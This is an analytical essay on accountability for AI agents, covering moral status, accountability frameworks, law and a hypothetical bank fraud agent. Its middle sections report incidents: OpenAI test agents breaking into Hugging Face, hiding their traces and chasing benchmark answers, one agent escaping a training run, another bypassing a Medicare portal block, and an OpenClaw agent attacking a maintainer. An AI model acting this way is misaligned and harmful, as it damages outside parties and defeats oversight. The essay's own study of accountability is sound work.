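The discussion so far has mostly assumed that restrictions don't harm the system. Véliz says that we don't need an algorithm's permission to modify or terminate it, because it has no values and doesn't care about its own existence. That reason wouldn't apply to a system that did care. Similarly, if Sparrow's robot soldier could suffer, we could punish it, but we would also have to protect it. Véliz sets aside what we might owe to algorithms, but she accepts that any moral agent is also owed moral consideration. So anyone who says that a shutdown really punished a system can't also say that its operators may shut it down for any reason they like.

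Harm may not require suffering. Philosophers disagree about whether something can be bad for a person if she never feels it, as when colleagues ruin her reputation without her ever finding out. If it can, operators might harm a system with lasting aims by ending its work, even if the system has no experiences. Otherwise, harm depends on whether the system feels anything, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

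If shutdown could harm the bank's agent, the reason for a restriction would also affect what the bank owed the agent. When the bank raised its threshold after reading a court ruling, it wasn't blaming anyone, so it didn't need to hear a defence. It would still owe the agent the same fair treatment owed to the driver who had a seizure. A hearing matters more when the restriction depends on a disputed claim about what the agent did. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, false reports got compliant agents removed, which was a flaw in the enforcement system. If removal had harmed those agents, it would also have been unjust to each of them, much as it would be unjust for the bank to dismiss the clerk on the word of a jealous colleague.

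The hearing wouldn't always have to come before the restriction. A bank that suspects a clerk of theft can suspend him on full pay immediately and hear his side later. It could likewise block an AI agent right away from freezing accounts, and keep the agent's parameters and memory until somebody had examined the case. This pause might do the agent very little harm if it could later resume where it left off. But if the bank deleted the agent, a successful appeal would come too late to restore it.

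The agent's testimony would need careful checking, since a system with a stake in the outcome would, like the clerk, have a reason to mislead the hearing. There is no serious case for giving such a hearing to a fraud score with a threshold. The question is more open for an agent with memory and lasting aims. A bank that is unsure can at least keep a copy of the parameters, which costs far less than training them again.

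## Who asks the questions, who judges, and who pays

The bank has restricted its agent, but nobody outside the bank has asked for an explanation, and the customer is still waiting for someone to reimburse her for the late fee her landlord charged. People who study accountability in government would say the bank's response lacks most of what accountability means.

### Bovens's definition and Kun's chain

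*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) quotes Mark Bovens's 2007 definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. Bovens wrote only that the actor "may face consequences", so a clerk who is cleared at a hearing is still accountable to it, because the hearing could have gone against him.

Maranke Wieringa adapted the definition to AI in 2020. In her version, developers, users and others must give forums such as regulators an account of a system, explaining and justifying its design, use and results. Each may be accountable for all or only part of the system. Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi also define accountability in AI in terms of answerability. They require that the actor recognise the forum's authority, that the forum be able to question the actor, and that the actor's power be limited. A complaints office that the bank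 could safely ignore would not be enough.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes the accountability process as a series of steps. Someone delegates a task to an AI agent. A forum asks for an explanation, receives a response, debates it, reaches a judgement and imposes a sanction. Finally, somebody updates the AI. The process can also return to an earlier step, for instance when the forum needs more information to reach a judgement.

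Kun's oldest example is Magna Carta. In 1215 the English barons gained the right to elect 25 of their own, any four of whom could take a complaint to the king and demand redress. If he did nothing, the 25 could use force. A king who corrected the same abuses for reasons unrelated to the barons would have improved just as much, but he wouldn't have been accountable to them.

Kun accepts that an update could sometimes count as part of a sanction, but he keeps the two separate because he wants accountability to improve future conduct as well as deal with past conduct. He also insists that there is no accountability without a sanction. His chain allows someone to go straight from a request or a debate to an update, since people often fix a problem as soon as someone asks about it. Staffan Lindberg, whom Kun cites, takes a narrower view and counts only sanctions for failing to answer properly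 as part of accountability. For Lindberg, fining the bank for hiding its logs would be part of accountability, but fining it for the wrongful freeze would not.

Kun is less clear about who the actor is. His diagram assigns some of the steps to the AI, but in his definition the forum questions "a responsible party" about the AI. The definition makes more sense for the bank's agent, which can't respond to anyone.

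### Where the bank's new threshold fits

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 is an update in Kun's sense. The bank can get there with or without the other steps.

| | A manager notices more complaints | The bank reviews its own system | A regulator takes up the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | Nobody | The risk department | The regulator, for the customer |
| Who explains? | Nobody | The fraud team | The bank |
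| Who judges? | Nobody | A senior manager | The regulator |
| What does the bank have to bear? | Nothing | Nothing | A fine, and an order to refund the late fee |
| New threshold | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The regulator's case includes every step, and the actor in it is the bank.

The internal review has some value. Kun accepts that a manager who reviews developers' work can be a forum for them, and the clerk's disciplinary hearing was internal too. But the bank could find the clerk at fault without blaming itself. When it reviews its agent, the reviewers work for the organisation that chose the threshold, saves money through automatic freezes and would have to pay if it found itself at fault. The reviewers may be honest, but the customer has no way to check.

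Private users skip the same steps. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one woman found that her agent had modified files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. She changed its permissions to read-only. She was the injured party, the judge and the operator, and she didn't need to consult anyone because the files were hers. Another participant told her agent that it had hurt her when it failed to remember her, and then discussed changes to its design with it. That is closer to Kun's debate, although she imposed no sanction.

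A bank's agent affects other people's money, so the bank has much less right to decide the matter alone. The same is true of a company whose agents break into other people's computers.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents find and exploit software flaws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's investigation, which traced the agents' activity from 9 to 13 July. The agents got in through two flaws in the software that processes datasets. The only customer content they reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested links to benchmarks like ExploitGym.

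Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had taken part. OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August, writing that several models had been involved, mainly an internal research model with reduced safeguards. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also published their own reports. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, they found that about 700 agents had taken part and had tried to hide what they had done.

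The investigators disagreed about what the agents were after. Hugging Face's team thought the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The disagreement would matter a great deal if anyone had to decide what the agents deserved, but it matters much less for judging OpenAI, whose containment failed either way.

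METR and Redwood could examine the evidence and publish their conclusions, but they could not fine OpenAI or make it answer questions. A state government can do both. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November.

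The power to demand answers may have led OpenAI to disclose more incidents. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told the state's investigators about more than 80. These incidents weren't necessarily successful attacks, and California has yet to prove its allegations in court. But if the figures are right, the public had heard about only about a third of the incidents when the state sued.

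The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta rejecting the idea of "rogue AI systems run amok". He blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. A spokesperson for OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The two sides have begun to debate, but mostly through the press. When Bonta sued, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that no court had ruled on the claims, so the case had produced no judgement or sanction.

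OpenAI said it was better isolating its test environments, restricting their internet access, tightening control of access to model weights and monitoring agents more closely. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, slowed the pace of development, and the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns. OpenAI chose all of these restrictions itself, months before any court could rule on whether it had done wrong.

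They may have been good choices, and waiting for a verdict before securing the test environment would have been absurd, but it is hard to know whether they were enough. California alleges that on 20 September, after the first round of improvements, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a person intervened. A company can discover such a weakness without a forum, but an outside forum can insist on being told about it.

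So far, people and organisations have borne the costs. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and deal with the flaws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, says it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. It has also sued OpenAI, which calls the suit "without merit". OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' past activity.

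California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two companies named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than the cost of a day of that review. The court could count violations very differently, though. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky, which could be a much larger sum.

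### The Australian hearing

The Australian parliament's October hearing is a better example of questioning. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. When a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

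OpenAI learned of the breach in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public address. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister's complaint about the delay. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions in Sydney before a committee of 12 members of parliament. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* notes that Altman had declined to appear.

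The committee asked not only about the agent's actions but also why OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers at once. Kwon replied that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted more facts first, and he conceded that this was "not good enough". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. People were responsible for the delay in contacting ministers, so the committee could not have learned the reason for it from a log of the agent's actions.

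Committee members and ministers stated their opinions openly, and the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". That was her own judgment, and the committee imposed no penalty at the hearing. The government had separately set up a taskforce, which would consider whether anyone had committed a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

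Some of the updates Kwon described were to OpenAI's own conduct. The company would now notify affected organisations immediately, even before it understood an incident. It was also monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper use of the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this had helped the company alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, compared with nearly three months for the Medicare portal.

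The forum can't ask about a breach unless someone reports it. Australia is considering a law that would make such reports mandatory, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome one. If the law included penalties for failing to report, they would be sanctions of the kind Lindberg has in mind.

The government had to answer questions too. The prime minister wanted to know why its own systems had failed to notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described emails and text messages that revealed delays and worries in Canberra. The Australian case had a livelier debate than the Californian one and a weaker threat of punishment, but in both cases the forum dealt with the company and only discussed the agents.

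### What the law can make firms do

Restricting an agent doesn't compensate the people it has harmed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what it could do in a booking system. The agent couldn't undo this when its user asked it to. Shutting it down would have protected other people on the list, but would not have given the stranger their place back.

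Someone therefore has to cover the loss, and today the law makes people and firms responsible. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for practices it bans. For most other breaches by those who provide or deploy AI systems, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent. Many duties concerning high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or later. Even then, they might not apply to the bank's agent, because the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud detection.

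American law varies by state. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both target developers of the most powerful models, so neither would help the bank's customer. Bonta's claims against OpenAI are based on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older ideas and not specific to AI.

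Authorities can also order restrictions. Under the AI Act, national authorities can require a company to withdraw a dangerous system from the market, and the European Commission can do the same with general-purpose models. In the United States, the government's directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to disable both for a time. California is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI, including monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The non-profit is suing for an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission.

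If a court grants such an order after finding OpenAI at fault, the restriction will be a consequence that a forum imposed, unlike the very similar restrictions OpenAI has already adopted. But the court would be addressing OpenAI, which would have to explain itself to the judge if the agents then entered another company's systems.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt that holding one firm responsible will always work. Regulation generally assumes that a firm can foresee and control the risks of its activities. With AI, knowledge and control are spread along a supply chain. A model's developer knows its general weaknesses but not how a bank will use it. A software company may adapt it into a fraud-detection agent without knowing everything the developer knows. The bank knows how it will use the agent but may not know about problems further up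 the chain. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible and give the others duties that match their contribution, knowledge and control.

They also point out that the law doesn't make people responsible for every failure of an agent or a machine. Much depends on whether they could have foreseen the failure and guarded against it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reply that a firm needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. They argue that a firm can hardly claim nobody could have expected an agent to exceed its instructions when companies have published so many such incidents, and that the agent's unpredictability is itself part of the risk.

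Their reply seems right for the bank. The bank couldn't have predicted this customer's case, but it knew its threshold would catch some honest people. The reply is less helpful to a small firm that buys an agent with a hidden defect, and in that case Reed and colleagues' division of duties is more attractive.

### When the system takes the blame

Some people worry that blaming an AI system will shield the people who made it. Air Canada tried a defense of this kind in 2024. Its chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about fares, and the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible.

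The same temptation appears in descriptions of the Hugging Face case. Newspapers wrote of "rogue" agents, and OpenAI described them as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". No human had directed the individual actions, but DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because people had set up the test. OpenAI still didn't try to leave responsibility with the agents. Kwon apologised on the company's behalf, and both California and the Australian committee approached the company directly. These cases give little support to the idea that talk of rogue AI is enough for a firm to escape responsibility. But both cases drew worldwide attention, and a tenant with a frozen account can't count on an attorney general to intervene.

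*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) uses the term *ethics sinks* for arrangements in which responsibility is lost once an AI system takes part in an organisation's work. Schmitz and Bryson argue that these sinks result from design decisions, so an organisation that creates one is negligent. They want organisations to keep clear lines of human accountability, to let staff check that the systems they use are working properly, and to use AI only where it doesn't undermine the organisation's legitimacy or long-term stability.

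On this view, the bank could restrict its agent without shielding anyone, as long as a named manager still had to answer for the threshold. The restriction would shield people if the bank treated it as the end of the matter. Deletion is especially convenient for the bank, because deleting the agent and the logs after a complaint also destroys the best evidence about the bank's own decisions. A regulator should therefore want the bank to suspend the agent first and delete it only after the inquiry, if at all.

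Blame can also move to a junior employee. Suppose the bank's restriction is that a person must approve every freeze, and the reviewer gets 400 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Reed and colleagues warn that people in her position may rubber-stamp what the system suggests. Her name will be on the approval for the next wrongful freeze, though the manager who set her workload had far more to do with it. Adding a human reviewer adds accountability only if she has the time and authority to reject the system's suggestions.

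### When there is nobody to question

Nguyen and colleagues study cases where accountability is impossible however hard people try. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 worked on technical questions, 7 on legal questions and 7 on questions that were both social and technical. They found 20 conditions, in nine categories, that can rule out accountability. For example, a system may be too opaque to explain, the actor may be unable to bear a sanction, or responsibility may be spread among too many people. They also found eight ways one category can make another worse, as when commercial secrecy makes a system harder to understand.

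Two of the conditions appeared only in the interviews. Some interviewees asserted that certain actors can't be sanctioned, without saying what legal or moral status an actor would need. Others showed that practitioners may not know about accountability standards or may never encounter them.

The researchers then turned the 20 conditions into a questionnaire and applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source program that people use to run AI agents. They found 17 of the 20. In one incident, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected an OpenClaw agent's contribution, and the agent attacked him. The agent was using a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. The agent was the only visible actor, and it couldn't answer for itself in the way accountability requires. A website could sensibly have blocked its account, but that would have contained the agent without holding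 it accountable.

Nguyen and colleagues use "impossible" to mean that nobody can achieve accountability under the existing arrangement, and they accept that changing the arrangement may make it possible. A website that required every agent to have a named operator would have given the volunteer someone to complain about. Practitioners' ignorance of standards also seems more like a problem that training could fix than a permanent obstacle.

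The evidence is also limited. The researchers conducted the interviews for a broader project, and one of them coded all the transcripts, though the others reviewed the results. They applied the questionnaire to OpenClaw themselves, using three public sources. The study provides a useful list of things to check, but the score of 17 doesn't measure how unaccountable OpenClaw is. Some of the same conditions would probably hold for the bank's agent, such as its inability to bear a sanction, but the customer at least knows which bank to sue.

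### A proof about shared responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a stronger claim of impossibility and offer a mathematical proof. They model people and AI agents who produce outcomes together, and ask whether anyone can divide the responsibility among individuals in a way that meets four conditions:

- Individuals bear responsibility only if they contributed causally to the outcome.
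- Nobody bears more responsibility than their ability to foresee the outcome allows.
- At least one individual bears a significant share for every type of outcome.
- The shares add up to the whole.

The proof also makes some assumptions about the group. People and AI agents must influence one another in a loop, as when an agent's scores affect an employee's decisions, which later become the agent's training data. The agents' actions must be a mixture of a particular mathematical form. Every agent must also have enough autonomy, which Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

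The threshold for autonomy is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the smallest such loop, so a loop of two has a threshold of 0.5. No division of responsibility can meet all four conditions if autonomy is above the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga show how to construct one that does when autonomy is below it.

As a simplified example, suppose the bank's agent scores 0.8 for acting outside approval and 0.75 for independent beliefs, which gives an autonomy of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If each of the two members of the loop can foresee, and so bear, at most the remaining 0.4, their shares add up to no more than 0.8, leaving at least a fifth of the responsibility unassigned.

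In this model, more audits or better logs don't solve the problem while the agent's autonomy stays the same. But the bank could restrict the agent by requiring approval more often. If that cut the 0.8 to 0.4, the agent's autonomy would fall to 0.3, well below the threshold. Restrictions may therefore be needed to keep the people around the agent accountable, which is a separate purpose from punishing the agent.

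Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that their theorem holds only within their model, in which the pattern of interaction doesn't change during the period they analyse. The theorem therefore doesn't show that nobody can be accountable for what autonomous agents do. Their tests on 3,000 synthetic groups confirm that the mathematics behaves as expected, but not that real companies resemble the model.

The law can also reject one of the four conditions. A court drops the condition about foresight if it makes the bank refund the late fee whether or not anyone could have foreseen the freeze. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention joint and several liability, under which a court that can't divide a harm among several defendants can make any one of them pay for all of it. This may be unfair to a defendant who contributed little, but the customer gets her money, and the defendants can argue about their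 shares afterwards.

### Narrowing an agent's standing

Blycha and colleagues propose a way to connect restrictions on AI agents with someone who can be held accountable. An independent register would link each agent to an identified *legal person*, a human being or an organisation that can own property and be sued. Computer-readable legal instruments would set out what the agent is authorised to do. Before the agent acted, software would check the action against those instruments, allow or refuse it, and keep a record.

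This goes further than ordinary access controls. For example, a company might let its agent buy from an approved supplier, up to $1,000 an order. A control that only checks the connection to the supplier would let a $5,000 order through. The proposed software would check the amount and refuse it. If the agent got around the check, the supplier's records could reveal the discrepancy.

After a verified breach, the agent would lose some of its standing. It could do less, and other registered parties would accept less from it, until someone remedied the breach. The legal effect would fall throughout on the person or organisation behind the agent. The restriction would then be part of an accountability relation in which the company is the actor. The company would have to deal properly with the breach to restore its agent's standing, much as a shipowner has to settle a claim to get an arrested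 vessel back.

The purpose of a restriction depends on what counts as a remedy. If engineers only need to repair the agent, the restriction is a precaution that ends when the danger does. If the company must also compensate those it harmed, the restriction becomes a way to get them paid. Requiring compensation would do more for the bank's customer, because each day of restriction would give the bank a financial reason to refund her.

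Blycha and colleagues admit that contracts between registered parties don't settle what happens to outsiders. The landlord isn't a party to the bank's contracts, and Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. Unless a contract or a new law provides for them, outsiders would have to rely on ordinary negligence law and similar doctrines. A determined operator could also run unregistered agents elsewhere, although registered businesses could refuse to deal with them. The proposal still needs testing in practice.

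It also depends on the agent breaching its written authority, which the bank's agent never did. The software would have allowed the freeze and recorded it as proper. The customer would need a forum that could question the rule itself and ask the bank why it was willing to leave her without money for a weekend.
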